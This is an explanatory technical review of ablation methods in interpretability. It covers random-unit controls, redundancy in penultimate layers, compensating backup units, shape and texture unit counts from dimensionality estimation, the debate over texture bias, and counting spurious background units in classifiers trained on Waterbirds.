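Removing units can lower a model's performance even when the ranking is useless, so a removal test needs a control that removes the same number of random units. In *Different types of syntactic agreement recruit the same units*, mean ablation of the top 1% of units for a grammatical rule lowered performance by 7.88% on average, while mean ablation of random units lowered it by 5.82%. About three quarters of the drop therefore did not depend on the ranking.

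Tests that keep only the top-ranked units need the same control. In *Sparse but Not Simpler*, Zhang (2026) looked for small sets of components, called nodes, that reproduce the decisions of DeiT-III, an image transformer, about a single class. Most nodes are single activations, and Zhang replaced every node outside the set with its mean. On a test with equal numbers of images from inside and outside the class, these sets agreed with the full model on about 90% of images, while random sets of the same size agreed on at most 68%. The search clearly found better sets than random selection did, but the 90% should be compared with 68% rather than the 50% expected from guessing.

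Removing random units is still an imperfect control if the top-ranked units have larger activations, because removing the top-ranked units then disturbs the network more. Kousar and Zia (2026) designed a control for this in *Size-Matched Nulls Reveal What Block Ablation Measures in MambaVision*, although they removed whole blocks of layers instead of units. For each block, they calculated the change that mean ablation makes to the activations, then shuffled that change across channels. The shuffled change has the same size and is applied at the same place, but has no relation to what the block computed.

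In the smallest of three MambaVision image networks, removing one block lowered accuracy by 0.34 percentage points on average, and the control, a shuffled version of the same change, lowered it by almost exactly as much. The 90% interval for the average difference was −0.044 to +0.016 points. In DeiT-Small, another image transformer, real removals lowered accuracy by up to 4.2 points more than shuffled ones, so comparing the two can reveal when a block's content matters. Without the control, someone could easily mistake a position in the network that is sensitive to disruption for an important component.

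### Accuracy on the attribute and accuracy on the task

An experimenter can test how well the remaining units classify the background or the bird. The two results can differ, as they did for units A and C in the earlier three-unit network. Successfully removing a spurious attribute should lower accuracy on that attribute but raise task accuracy on minority groups. If average task accuracy drops after "background units" are removed, the classifier may have relied on the background, the units may also have carried information about the bird, or the replacement value may have been poor.

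### How well do random subsets of a layer work?

The worked example assumed that any 30 units were as good as any other 30. Nanda, Speicher and colleagues (2023) found in *Diffused Redundancy in Pre-trained Representations* that this is roughly true of real image networks. Using networks trained on ImageNet, they trained new linear classifiers for other tasks on random subsets of the penultimate layer. They then looked for the largest share of units they could drop while keeping, on average, at least 90% of the full layer's accuracy.

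| Network | Units in penultimate layer | CIFAR-10 (10 classes) | Pets (37 classes) | CIFAR-100 (100 classes) | Flowers (102 classes) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-S/16 | 384 | 70% | 80% | 50% | 50% |
| ViT-S/32 | 384 | 70% | 70% | 50% | 50% |
| ResNet-18 | 512 | 80% | 90% | 50% | 50% |
| ResNet-50 | 2,048 | 90% | 90% | 50% | 20% |
| WideResNet-50-2 | 2,048 | 95% | 95% | 80% | 50% |
| VGG-16 | 4,096 | 95% | 95% | 80% | 80% |

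In ResNet-50, which most Waterbirds classifiers use, a random tenth of the layer's units is enough for CIFAR-10, but Flowers needs four fifths. Nanda and colleagues suggest that tasks with more classes need more units. Distinguishing two backgrounds might therefore need very few, though they didn't test such a task.

The percentages partly reflect how wide each layer is. The share needed for CIFAR-10 ranges from 5% to 30%, but the number needed is roughly 100 to 200 units in every network. When Nanda and colleagues trained versions of ResNet-50 with narrower penultimate layers, the redundancy shrank, and a version with eight units in that layer needed more than 90% of them. The number of sufficient units is therefore easier to compare across networks than their share of the layer.

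Units can be redundant without being exact copies of each other. When k was above about 20% of the layer's units, a random subset of k units performed about as well as the layer's top k principal components, the k directions that capture the most variation in the activations. So almost any subset that large captures most of the variation that k numbers can capture. Dropout made almost no difference at any strength, though it might be expected to spread information more widely.

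Given these results, a keep test with refitting is quite easy to pass. If the 200 units ranked highest for the background predict it well, 200 random units may do nearly as well. The ranking is informative only to the extent that the top-ranked units predict the background better than random ones.

The result also depends on the refitting. Zhang found that DeiT-III lost about a quarter of its accuracy when a random 10% of its nodes were set to their means and nothing was refitted. The nodes were spread over every layer, so the comparison with Nanda and colleagues is loose, but it suggests that a network can contain a lot of redundant information without being able to use it when units fail.

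Nanda and colleagues also found that the accuracy lost by dropping units came mainly from a few classes. A classifier that keeps 90% of its original accuracy on average can therefore still lose much of its accuracy on one class. If the classifier uses a spurious attribute, the loss might be concentrated in one of the minority groups.

### Why do single units seem both unimportant and essential?

If information is spread this widely, removing one unit should rarely matter. Morcos and colleagues tested whether it matters more for units that respond mainly to one class. They measured this with

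selectivity = (μ_max − μ_rest)/(μ_max + μ_rest)

where μ_max is the unit's mean activation on the class it responds to most and μ_rest is its mean over all other classes. A unit that averages 0.9 on dogs and 0.1 on everything else has a selectivity of 0.8.

Morcos and colleagues set units to zero one at a time and measured the effect on the network's overall loss. In a small network that recognises handwritten digits, the correlation between selectivity and damage was 0.095. In a convolutional network trained on CIFAR-10 it was −0.428, so removing selective units did less damage than removing others, though nearly all of this negative correlation came from the early layers. In a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet, removing highly selective units was no more harmful than removing others. They concluded that methods based on highly selective units may be misleading.

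Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2018), in *Revisiting the Importance of Individual Units in CNNs via Ablation*, repeated this kind of experiment but looked at each class separately. In an AlexNet trained to recognise 365 kinds of place, they removed a unit that responds to beds. Overall accuracy fell only from 50.6% to 50.4%, but accuracy on youth hostels fell by 23 points and on bedrooms by 15. Removing a waterfall unit lowered accuracy on the waterfall class by 50 points. For more than half of the units in the last convolutional layer, removing that unit alone lowered accuracy on at least one class by over 10 points.

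The two studies are compatible because averaging hides damage to individual classes. A 23-point drop in one of 365 equally common classes lowers average accuracy by only 0.06 points, and small gains in other classes can cancel that loss. Zhou and colleagues confirmed that a unit's selectivity is a poor guide to the overall damage from removing it, but found that removing more selective units did more damage to the class most affected.

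Some of these class-level drops are probably noise, since each is the largest of 365 and each class had only 200 test images. To account for this, Zhou and colleagues also removed random directions, meaning random mixtures of units. This lowered accuracy on the worst-affected class less than removing real units did. They also removed units in sequence, each time choosing the one whose removal most lowered accuracy on a given class. On average, removing five units lowered the class's accuracy by about 28 points and removing ten lowered it by more than 40, while removing random units made almost no difference.

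Bau and colleagues tested both removing and keeping groups of the 512 units in the last convolutional layer of VGG-16, again with 365 kinds of place. They ranked the units by how much removing each one lowered accuracy on a class in the training images, then tested groups of units on separate images. They set removed units to zero and did not retrain the network. For each class, they measured balanced accuracy at distinguishing that class from all the others, where guessing gives 50%.

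| Units left in the layer | Accuracy on "ski resort" | Accuracy over all 365 classes |
|---|---|---|
| All 512 | 81.4% | 53.3% |
| All but the top 4 | 64.0% | not given |
| All but the top 20 | 53.5% | 52.6% |
| Only the top 20 | 77.7% | 2.1% |

The top four units for the ski resort class detected snow, mountains, houses and trees. This class was fairly typical. Across all classes, removing a class's top 20 units reduced accuracy on that class to an average of 53.0%, and keeping only those 20 lowered it by an average of 3.6 percentage points.

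Twenty units, or 4% of the layer, are thus both sufficient and necessary for the trained network to recognise a typical class. This need not conflict with diffused redundancy, because Bau and colleagues left the rest of the network fixed, while Nanda and colleagues refitted the final classifier. A network that almost never predicts "ski resort" scores about 50% on a balanced test, even if its other 492 units contain plenty of information about ski resorts. The same thing happened in the worked example when zero ablation left the threshold wrong. The near-chance result shows that the network relies on those 20 units, but not that they alone carry information about the class.

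A trained network can depend on a unit that it did not have to develop. Leavitt and Morcos (2020), in *Selectivity considered harmful*, added a penalty on class selectivity during training. In a ResNet-20 trained on CIFAR-10, they cut average selectivity by a factor of 2.5 with no loss of accuracy, and by a factor of about 20 with a loss of about 2%. Networks with similar accuracy can therefore organise the same information very differently, and a count of background units from one training run may not hold for another.

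For spurious attributes, looking at each combination of label and attribute is the equivalent of looking at each class. Waterbirds on land barely affect average accuracy, so a remove test that reports only the average could miss the main effect of removing the background.

### When the remaining units compensate

Redundancy also means that the effects of removing units one at a time may not add up to the effect of removing them together. In MambaVision, Kousar and Zia found that removing all blocks of one type did 3.7 to 8.4 times as much damage as the sum of the individual removals. Combining shuffled changes of the same size increased the damage much less, so most of the extra damage came from losing what the blocks jointly computed.

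In a well-studied task, GPT-2 reads a sentence about Mary and John in which John gives someone a drink, and has to predict "Mary". Three attention heads, which are components that move information between words, are responsible for much of the prediction. But removing them changes the model's preference for the right name over the wrong one by only 0.28, from an initial 2.57, because eight backup heads make up for most of the loss. Gong, Lu and colleagues (2026) report in *Conditional Co-Ablation* that removing the main heads and the backups together does 1.9 times as much damage as the sum of their individual effects.

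Backup units are a serious problem for rankings. Gong and colleagues prove that a completely dormant backup can get the same score as an irrelevant unit under any method that scores each unit separately in the intact network. They instead measure how much the effect of removing each candidate grows once the main heads are gone. This ranking scored 0.941 at distinguishing the backup heads from others, on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The best method that used only the intact network scored 0.665.

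Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, offer a different explanation, in which compensating units are active all along. They studied how four language models judge whether statements are true. In each model they varied the signal in one or two important neurons along a scale λ, where 1 is the normal signal, 0 is neutral and −1 is the signal for the opposite answer. They then measured how much each later neuron or other direction contributed to the model's answer, and fitted a straight line:

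contribution = own + γλ

If γ is negative, the later unit opposes the important neuron even in the intact model. For example, with own = 1 and γ = −3, it contributes −2 normally and +1 when the signal is neutral. Its response to the signal has not changed, even though it seems to compensate. Of 81 later directions, 68 had a slope reliably different from zero, and 52 of these were negative. The proportion may not be typical, because Ahmad and colleagues chose directions linked to words for truth and falsehood. Zero, mean and resample ablation each set λ to a different and usually unknown value, which is another reason they give different estimates of a unit's importance.

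Some compensation comes from the network's design rather than from particular units. Transformers repeatedly divide their activations by a measure of their overall size, so removing some activations amplifies the rest. Zhang limited this amplification by never dividing by less than the intact model would. Without that limit, the sets of nodes Zhang found reproduced the model's decisions much less faithfully.

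None of these mechanisms operates in the penultimate layer of a network like ResNet-50. Its units do not feed into one another, and the final layer only adds up their contributions wᵢhᵢ, so removing a group changes each class score by exactly the sum of the individual changes. Accuracy can still fall abruptly. Suppose an image's score is 1.0 above the decision boundary and five background units contribute 0.3 each. Zeroing any three leaves the label unchanged, but zeroing a fourth flips it. All five would appear irrelevant if they were tested one at a time.

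## How many units carry texture, and how many carry shape?

Texture, such as an elephant's grey wrinkled skin, can be a spurious attribute, and it has some of the highest published unit counts. In *Shape or Texture*, Islam, Kowal and colleagues (2021) estimated that 692 of the 2,048 units in the penultimate layer of a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet carry texture and 349 carry shape.

Islam and colleagues got these numbers from a formula that divides the whole layer between shape, texture and everything else, rather than by labelling units one at a time, as Network Dissection does. The formula gives a sizeable share even to an attribute that the network ignores.

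### How dimensionality estimation works

The method, dimensionality estimation, comes from *A Disentangling Invertible Interpretation Network for Explaining Latent Representations* (Esser, Rombach and Ommer, 2020). It needs pairs of images that share either shape or texture but differ in the other. Islam and colleagues took photographs of single objects from PASCAL VOC 2012, which covers 20 kinds of object, and used a style-transfer program to repaint each photograph in five textures. A shape pair is the same photograph in two textures, and a texture pair is two photographs of different kinds of object in the same texture.

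For each unit i, they calculated the correlation between its activations on the two members of a pair, a and b, over many pairs:

ρᵢ = Cov(zᵢᵃ, zᵢᵇ) / √(Var(zᵢᵃ) · Var(zᵢᵇ))

A unit that responds only to texture has a correlation of 1 on texture pairs, because both members activate it equally. Islam and colleagues justify using correlation by its link to mutual information, which measures how much one activation reveals about the other. If a unit's activations follow a normal distribution,

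mutual information ≥ −½ log(1 − ρᵢ²)

With natural logarithms, this lower bound is 0 when ρᵢ is 0, 0.14 when ρᵢ is 0.5, and 0.83 when ρᵢ is 0.9. The assumption holds only approximately in ResNet-50 because its penultimate activations cannot be negative.

They then add up the correlations over all units to get one score s for shape and one for texture. A third, "residual" score stands for everything else, such as lighting. A function called a softmax turns the three scores into shares of the layer's N units:

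units for an attribute = N · exp(s) / (exp(s_shape) + exp(s_texture) + exp(s_residual))

Both attributes cover more than their names suggest. Islam and colleagues define shape as an object's outline, but the images in a shape pair also share the kind of object and the background layout. The images in a texture pair share colours as well as texture, because style transfer copies both.

### The counts for different networks

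All the networks in this table have 2,048 units in the penultimate layer.

| Network | Training images | Shape units | Texture units |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | ImageNet | 349 | 692 |
| ResNet-50 | Stylized ImageNet | 536 | 477 |
| ResNet-50 | Both, then ImageNet alone | 376 | 640 |
| ResNet-152 | ImageNet | 371 | 661 |
| BagNet-33 | ImageNet | 284 | 825 |
| BagNet-17 | ImageNet | 278 | 839 |
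| BagNet-9 | ImageNet | 276 | 841 |

Stylized ImageNet consists of ImageNet photographs repainted in other textures, so a network trained on it has to rely more on shape. BagNets are versions of ResNet-50 in which each feature depends on only a small patch of the image, at most 9, 17 or 33 pixels wide, so they cannot recognise shapes larger than that patch. The method ranks these networks in the expected order. Also as expected, training VGG-16 on Stylized ImageNet instead of ImageNet raises its shape count from 710 to 1,090 and lowers its texture count from 1,321 to 879.

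Islam and colleagues also applied the method to each of ResNet-50's five stages, which are successive groups of layers. In the ImageNet version, shape's share rises from 12.5% in the first stage to 17.0% in the last, while texture's falls from 42.2% to 33.8%. Training on Stylized ImageNet makes almost no difference to the first three stages, but raises shape's share to 17.7% in the fourth and 26.2% in the fifth. (An appendix table gives 14.1% and 40.2% for the last layer of the ImageNet version, but these are the second-stage figures.)

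### What count does an ignored attribute get?

The published formula cannot have produced these counts. It sets the residual score to the number of units, 2,048, which is also the highest possible sum of correlations. To get 692 texture units and 349 shape units, the texture correlations would have to add up to 2,047.6 and the shape correlations to 2,046.9. Nearly every unit would then have to stay the same both when the texture changed and when the photograph changed, which is impossible for a unit that varies at all.

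The code that Esser and Rombach released for the method divides each attribute's summed covariance by the summed variance, which gives a kind of average correlation with a maximum of 1. It sets the residual score to 1. An attribute with zero correlation scores 0 but still gets a share of the layer, because exp(0) is 1. If the network ignores both attributes, each gets 1/(1 + 1 + e), or 21% of the layer.

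If Islam and colleagues scaled their scores in the same way, it is possible to work backwards from their counts to the average correlations, and to calculate what other layers would get:

| Layer of 2,048 units | Correlation on shape pairs | Correlation on texture pairs | Shape units | Texture units |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ignores both attributes | 0 | 0 | 434 | 434 |
| Zero correlation for shape, texture as in ResNet-50 | 0 | 0.62 | 366 | 684 |
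| Every unit responds only to texture | −0.25 | 1 | 256 | 895 |
| ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet | −0.06 | 0.62 | 349 | 692 |

ResNet-50 thus has 349 shape units, fewer than it would have if shape's correlation were zero. The correlation can be negative because the two members of a shape pair always have different textures. If a unit is more active than average on one of the five textures, it must be less active than average on the other four taken together. A unit that responds only to texture therefore has a correlation of −1/4 on shape pairs.

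BagNet-9 provides a check that doesn't depend on the code. Its units respond to patches only nine pixels wide, yet the method assigns it 276 shape units, close to the minimum of 256 that a layer responding only to texture would get. The first stage of ResNet-50 gets 12.5%, the same share as that minimum, though Islam and colleagues take this figure as evidence that early layers encode some shape.

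In the original paper, Esser and colleagues also trained a classifier to recognise handwritten digits in random colours, so colour did not help identify the digits. They call this classifier colour-invariant, but the method still assigns 11 of its 64 dimensions to colour, the same number that a colour correlation of zero would give.

These minimum counts understate how strongly texture dominates in the ImageNet network. We can treat each unit's response as roughly the sum of a part that depends on the texture and a part that depends on the photograph. After correcting for the negative correlation, the photograph accounts for about 10% of the variance in ResNet-50's activations and texture for a little over 60%. That ratio is about six to one, compared with two to one for the unit counts. In the Stylized ImageNet version, the photograph's share is about 40%, four times as large, although there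 are only half again as many shape units.

The counts also do not show how many units carry texture. An average correlation of 0.62 could mean that 1,280 units respond only to texture and the other 768 do not respond to it, or that all 2,048 units respond partly to texture. The method would report 692 in both cases, so it cannot show whether texture and shape share units. If they do, removing the texture units would also damage the core attribute.

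### Comparison with Network Dissection

Network Dissection counts individual units, and Islam and colleagues used it to check their texture estimates, counting every unit whose label was a texture, material or colour. They could not use it to check their shape estimates because it has no shape concepts.

| Network | Texture units, Network Dissection | Texture units, dimensionality estimation |
|---|---|---|
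| ResNet-152 | 433 | 661 |
| ResNet-101 | 481 | 667 |
| ResNet-50 | 499 | 692 |
| BagNet-33 | 592 | 825 |
| BagNet-17 | 623 | 839 |
| BagNet-9 | 537 | 841 |

The two methods rank the networks in the same order except for BagNet-9. Islam and colleagues suggest that its nine-pixel patches may be too small for some of the textures in Network Dissection's images.

They give two reasons why the absolute numbers differ. Both methods depend on arbitrary settings (the residual score and the softmax in one, the activation level and the 0.04 cut-off in the other), and "texture" means different things in the two sets of images. More basically, only one of the methods counts units, so there is no reason to expect 499 and 692 to agree. The agreement on order supports comparisons between networks, but it doesn't show whether a quarter, a third or nearly all of ResNet-50's last layer carries texture.

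### Do the top-ranked units matter most?

The correlations can rank individual units, even though the counts don't identify them. Islam and colleagues used this ranking in a keep test and a remove test. Both tests used a read-out, a small network trained on the frozen features of ResNet-50 to outline objects in ordinary photographs. One kind of read-out separates objects from the background, and another also labels the object at each pixel. Both kinds are scored by mean intersection over union (mIoU), here on a scale from 0 to 100.

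In the keep test, they trained new read-outs on only the top-ranked shape or texture units. Texture units gave better results in the ImageNet network, and shape units gave better results in the Stylized ImageNet network. They interpret this as a difference in what the two networks rely on. But the read-outs had to outline objects, which is a shape task, so the units ranked highest for texture in the ImageNet network must also carry a good deal of information about shape. The test also didn't include a comparison with random units. This matters because Nanda and colleagues found that a random tenth of this layer is enough for some simple tasks.

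For the remove test, they set the top-ranked units to zero and did not retrain the read-out. These are the scores for naming objects in the ImageNet network:

| Units removed | Top shape units | Top texture units | Top residual units |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50.9 | 50.9 | 50.9 |
| 100 | 46.4 | 44.7 | 46.7 |
| 200 | 40.0 | 39.7 | 44.2 |
| 300 | 38.0 | 37.6 | 40.0 |

Removing 300 residual units causes a drop of 10.9 points, compared with 12.9 for shape units and 13.3 for texture units. Most of the drop therefore has little to do with which attribute the units rank highly for. Some of it may occur because the read-out was not trained on inputs with zeroed units.

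The results for separating objects from background are no clearer. In the ImageNet network, removing 300 shape units lowers the score from 70.6 to 61.6, while removing 300 texture units lowers it only to 66.3. This difference fits the labels, but removing residual units lowers the score almost as much as removing shape units, to 62.9. In the Stylized ImageNet network, removing texture units lowers the score more than removing shape units does (to 55.0, against 58.6).

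Islam and colleagues also report that removing shape units hurts the Stylized ImageNet network more than the ImageNet one. Removing 300 of them lowers the Stylized ImageNet network's score on naming objects from 53.7 to 25.8. However, the starting scores match those they report elsewhere for a three-layer read-out on the Stylized ImageNet network and a one-layer read-out on the ImageNet network. The larger drop may therefore occur because the deeper read-out is more sensitive to missing inputs.

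The information the read-out needs to name objects is evidently spread well beyond the ImageNet network's top-ranked shape units. With the top 300 removed, the read-out still scores 38.0 on naming objects, while a one-layer read-out trained on an untrained ResNet-50 scores 6.1. If the network really had 349 shape units, removing the top 300 should have eliminated most of its information about shape.

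### Do networks gain shape units by losing texture units?

Oliveira, Marques and Oliveira (2023), in *Connecting metrics for shape-texture knowledge in computer vision*, applied dimensionality estimation to the penultimate layers of 624 networks trained on ImageNet, including many transformers. They state that they scale the scores by averaging the correlations over units and setting the residual score to 1. Shape's share ranged from about 18% to 27%, texture's from 21% to 32%, and the residual share from 50% to 55%. An attribute with zero correlation would have a share within the range for shape.

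Across the networks, the shares of shape and texture neurons had a correlation of −0.91, with a slope of about −1. Oliveira and colleagues conclude that as models gain shape neurons, they lose texture neurons in the same proportion.

Part of this pattern comes from the softmax. The three shares must add up to one, so raising the shape score lowers texture's share even if the texture score stays the same. This alone does not force a slope of −1, because the residual share could also change. Near the middle of the reported ranges, if the two scores varied independently and by equal amounts, the shares would still have a correlation of about −0.6 and a slope of about −0.65, roughly two thirds of the observed slope.

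The rest suggests that networks with higher texture scores tend to have lower shape scores. The design of the image pairs also favors this pattern, because variance in a unit's activation that comes from texture cannot also come from the photograph. If the two together explained all of the variance in every network, the slope would be about −0.97. The 2023 result is therefore equally consistent with a gradual shift within units that respond to both attributes and with texture units turning into shape units.

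Oliveira and colleagues found that networks with a larger share of shape units, out of the combined shape and texture units, tended to classify images by shape more often when shape and texture conflicted (correlation 0.66). The two measures used different images, but both sets were made with style transfer, so part of the correlation could reflect how networks respond to restyled images.

### Do image networks really rely on texture?

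When Islam and colleagues published their counts, the prevailing view was that convolutional networks are biased towards texture. This view came from the cue-conflict test, introduced by Geirhos and colleagues in 2018. The test uses style transfer to combine the shape of one object with the texture of another, such as a cat with elephant skin, and records whether the network classifies the image by its shape or its texture. When an ordinary ResNet-50's answer matches one of the two, it matches the texture about 77% of the time. More recently, researchers have disputed what this result shows.

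Burgert, Stoll and colleagues (2025), in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture*, object that test images combining one object's shape with another's texture favour texture. The borrowed texture fills the background as well as the object, and it brings colours and fragments of shape with it. They also argue that when cues conflict, a network may choose the more conspicuous one without depending on it in ordinary images. They instead weakened one cue at a time in photographs from 16 categories and measured how much of its original accuracy each network kept.

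| | Texture smoothed | Cut into a 3×3 grid and shuffled | Cut into a 6×6 grid and shuffled | Colour removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50, basic training | 80% | 83% | 28% | 92% |
| ResNet-50, modern training | 87% | 94% | 62% | 95% |
| ViT (a transformer) | 92% | 93% | 64% | 98% |
| CLIP (trained on images and text) | 95% | 96% | 76% | 98% |
| Humans | 98% | 97% | 76% | 100% |

Burgert and colleagues conclude that ResNet-50 relies mainly on local shape, meaning the shapes of an object's parts, which the finer shuffling destroys. But the comparison is uneven because, in the 800 ImageNet images they measured, smoothing left about 52% of the texture, while the finer shuffling left about 18% of the shape. Shuffling also creates artificial edges between the pieces. The 80% shows that ResNet-50 can manage without much fine texture, but comparing it with the 28% does not establish how much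 more the network relies on shape.

The features a network relies on also depend on its task. Burgert and colleagues trained ResNet-50s on satellite and aerial images, where classes such as fields and residential areas look like textures, and found that smoothing did much more damage. For most of their medical datasets, removing colour did much more damage. A count of texture units from ImageNet is therefore a poor guide to networks trained for other purposes.

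A second critique is that networks often recognise neither cue. *On the Reliability of Cue Conflict and Beyond* (Kim, Lee and colleagues, 2026) found that ImageNet-trained convolutional networks, when they can choose any of their classes, name the shape in only 4% of cue-conflict images and the texture in 21%. The usual score doesn't show this because it is a ratio. A network that recognises 8% of shapes and 2% of textures gets the same score as one that recognises 80% and 20%. Kim and colleagues made clearer images that show either a shape or a texture, and scored each network by how highly it ranks the right class. On these images, texture made up 0.49 of ResNet-50's combined score, compared with 0.77 on the cue-conflict images.

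That result contradicts the cue-conflict test less than it seems to, because Kim and colleagues test what a network can recognise from one cue alone, whereas the cue-conflict test measures which cue it follows when both are present. A network could recognise both equally well and still follow texture whenever they disagree. Across 32 versions of ResNet-50, they also found that the more accurate ones recognised both cues better, which does not suggest that networks must give up texture to gain shape.

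Work from the second half of 2026 is still divided in the same way. *Language Guidance for Supervised Vision Training* (2026) reports that standard image networks still mostly follow texture on a new set of images whose texture and shape conflict, and that language guidance during training shifts them towards shape. *The Shape of Events* (2026) reports a similar shift from a different training method, but describes it only as a change in preference, because the cue-conflict test does not establish reliance. *Shape-based Figure-Ground Organization in Vision Transformers* (2026) reports that probes separating objects from their backgrounds worked just as well in several recent transformers when the textures were random. Those transformers must therefore represent objects in a way that does not depend on texture, even if their classifications depend on it.

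These newer tests don't count units, but they change what we can conclude from the older counts. Islam and colleagues measured how units respond to repainted photographs, in which texture varies far more than in ordinary ones. By that measure, a third or more of ResNet-50's last layer can encode texture, and the network can still keep 80% of its accuracy when a filter smooths away about half of the texture.

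## How many last-layer units carry the background in classifiers trained on biased images?

The texture counts came from networks trained on ImageNet, where nobody had deliberately tied an attribute to a label. *Complexity Matters* (Qiu, Kuang and Goel, 2024) gives the most specific published count for a classifier trained on Waterbirds. Among the 2,048 penultimate units of a ResNet-50, it reports 135 for the bird, 72 for the background and 6 for both, and suggests that the network had formed two separate subnetworks. Other researchers have found many units in similar classifiers that respond to both core and spurious attributes. Much of the evidence on both sides comes from last-layer retraining.

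### How last-layer retraining works

A classifier can fail on minority groups even if its units encode the core attribute well, because its final layer may give too much weight to the spurious one. Kirichenko and colleagues found this in a ResNet-50 trained on Waterbirds. Its worst-group accuracy was 73.8% on ordinary test images but 93.7% when they replaced every background with plain grey. A network trained only on birds against grey did little better, at 95.5%.

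Their remedy keeps all the units and replaces only the final layer:

1. Train the whole network on the biased images as usual.
2. Discard the final layer and freeze everything before it.
3. Take a small set of new images and drop some from the larger groups until all groups are the same size.
4. Fit a new linear classifier (a logistic regression) that predicts the label from the penultimate activations.
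5. Repeat this with ten random balanced subsets and average the weights.

The balanced set is small compared with the number of units, so the new classifier could easily overfit. Kirichenko and colleagues therefore minimise

prediction error + λ(|w₁| + |w₂| + … + |wₙ|)

where λ sets the strength of the penalty on weights. This kind of penalty, called L1, makes many of the weights exactly zero. On Waterbirds, retraining raised worst-group accuracy from 74.9% to 92.9%. Average accuracy, weighted by the group sizes in the training data, fell from 98.1% to 94.2%.

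The improvement seems to come mainly from the balanced data. In *On the Unreasonable Effectiveness of Last-layer Retraining*, Hill, LaBonte and colleagues (2025) varied the ratio of minority to majority examples in the original training and in the retraining. Retraining clearly helped only when its data were better balanced than the original training data. On Waterbirds and CivilComments, worst-group accuracy after retraining had a correlation above 0.9 with that of a whole network trained at the same ratio.

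### Counting units with large weights

Qiu and colleagues used the same idea to count units. They refitted the last layer on group-balanced data, once to predict the core attribute and once to predict the spurious one. A unit counted as core or spurious if its weight in the corresponding fit was above a threshold, and as shared if both weights were. They did this for Waterbirds, CelebA and a version of Dominoes, a dataset that places a digit above a harder image.

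| Dataset | Weight threshold | Core units | Spurious units | Shared units | Shared units expected by chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 0.01 | 135 | 72 | 6 | 4.7 |
| Dominoes | 0.05 | 86 | 81 | 5 | 3.4 |
| CelebA | 0.01 | 149 | 134 | 12 | 9.7 |

The last column, which is not in the original paper, gives the average overlap between two sets of these sizes picked at random from 2,048 units. For Waterbirds it is 135 × 72/2,048 = 4.7. (The CelebA figure assumes that this network was also a ResNet-50.)

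In all three cases, the overlap is slightly larger than expected by chance. If the network kept the two attributes apart, we would expect the overlap to be smaller than chance. Few units are shared mostly because few get a large weight in either fit, and two sets that each make up 3% to 8% of a layer will rarely overlap much.

Qiu and colleagues also set the weights of the shared units to zero and measured how well the two fits still worked. Their scores are correlations rather than accuracies. With two equally common classes, the correlation equals 2 × accuracy − 1, so a score of 0 means guessing, and the Waterbirds core score of 0.834 means 91.7% accuracy. This table converts all the scores to accuracies:

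| Dataset | Core attribute, all units | Core attribute, shared units removed | Spurious attribute, all units | Spurious attribute, shared units removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 91.7% | 89.0% | 91.3% | 90.8% |
| Dominoes | 90.2% | 90.0% | 100% | 100% |
| CelebA | 90.7% | 89.6% | 78.9% | 77.1% |

Most of the accuracies barely change. The largest drop is for the bird in Waterbirds, where removing six units raises the error rate by a third, from 8.3% to 11.1%. Those six units may be unusually important, but Qiu and colleagues did not compare them with six random core units.

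A more informative test would have been to remove the 72 background units and check whether the remaining units could still predict the background. They probably could, given how much redundancy Nanda and colleagues found in the same layer of a ResNet-50.

### What the weights leave out

A large weight shows that a unit was useful to one fitted classifier. But a unit that carries information about the background can still get a small weight if other units already supply that information. How the fit divides weight among redundant units depends on the penalty.

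Suppose ten units are exact copies of one water detector, and the best prediction needs a total weight of 0.05 on them. An L1 penalty is the same however the fit divides this weight, so one copy may get all of it. An L2 penalty, the other common choice, sums the squared weights, which favours an equal split of 0.005 each. In that case, a threshold of 0.01 would count one background unit in the L1 fit and none in the L2 fit, although all ten units carry the background.

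Qiu and colleagues do not say which penalty they used for their counts. Their general procedure uses the default settings of the software library scikit-learn, which apply an L2 penalty, but they used a heavy L1 penalty in at least one other experiment. The fit clearly has a large effect on the count, because 1,622 units in the original Waterbirds classifier were above the same threshold before any refitting. The threshold is also five times as high for Dominoes as for the other datasets. A unit with larger activations needs a smaller weight to have the same effect, so a fixed threshold can miss it.

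Le, Schlötterer and Seifert (2023), in *Is Last Layer Re-Training Truly Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations?*, retrained the last layer of a ResNet-50 on Waterbirds, using Kirichenko and colleagues' settings. On average, 65% of the weights were zero, leaving about 720 units in use for recognising the bird. That is more than five times the 135 that Qiu and colleagues found on the same dataset. On ISIC, the skin-lesion dataset in which coloured patches appear only beside benign lesions, 96% of the weights were zero, leaving about 80 units.

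Counts also vary between training runs. *Large Learning Rates Simultaneously Achieve Robustness to Spurious Correlations and Compressibility* (2025) compares two ResNet-18s trained on coloured digits at different learning rates. It assigns each last-layer channel to either the digit or the spurious colour, whichever the channel tracks more closely. The digit's share was 55.4% in one network and 85.9% in the other, which leaves roughly 230 and 70 of the 512 channels for colour. These counts don't show whether accuracy on the minority groups depends on a few "critical" channels, as *Uncovering Memorization Effect in the Presence of Spurious Correlations* (2025) proposes.

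Qiu and colleagues have better evidence for separate subnetworks from small networks trained on strings of +1s and −1s. In one task, the label was the product of ten inputs, and the product of four others matched it 90% of the time. A unit's incoming weights show which inputs it depends on, and after training most units depended mainly on the ten (core units) or mainly on the four (spurious units). In tasks of this kind, core units had about 1.6 times as much weight in the final layer as spurious units before retraining on balanced data, and 57 times as much afterward. But the two attributes occupy different inputs by design, and Qiu and colleagues acknowledge that real attributes may not be so separate.

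### Scoring units by where they respond

In the 2023 study, Le and colleagues also looked at heat maps of where individual units were active in ISIC images. Some units followed the lesion, and others followed the patch or irrelevant regions such as the edge of the image. A third kind responded to the lesion when there was no patch and to the patch when there was one. Le and colleagues gave examples of each kind but did not count the units in each.

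Le, Schlötterer and Seifert (2025), in *An XAI-based Analysis of Shortcut Learning in Neural Networks*, replaced this inspection with a measure called the neuron spurious score. For unit i, the score is

sᵢ = (1/N) Σⱼ |bᵢⱼ ∩ mⱼ| / |bᵢⱼ|

Here mⱼ is the set of pixels that show the spurious attribute in image j, and bᵢⱼ is the set of pixels where the unit's heat map is above a threshold. The vertical bars mean the number of pixels in a set, and N is the number of images. The score is the average share of the unit's active region that falls on the spurious attribute. If that share is 60% in one image and 20% in another, the unit's score over the two images is 0.4.

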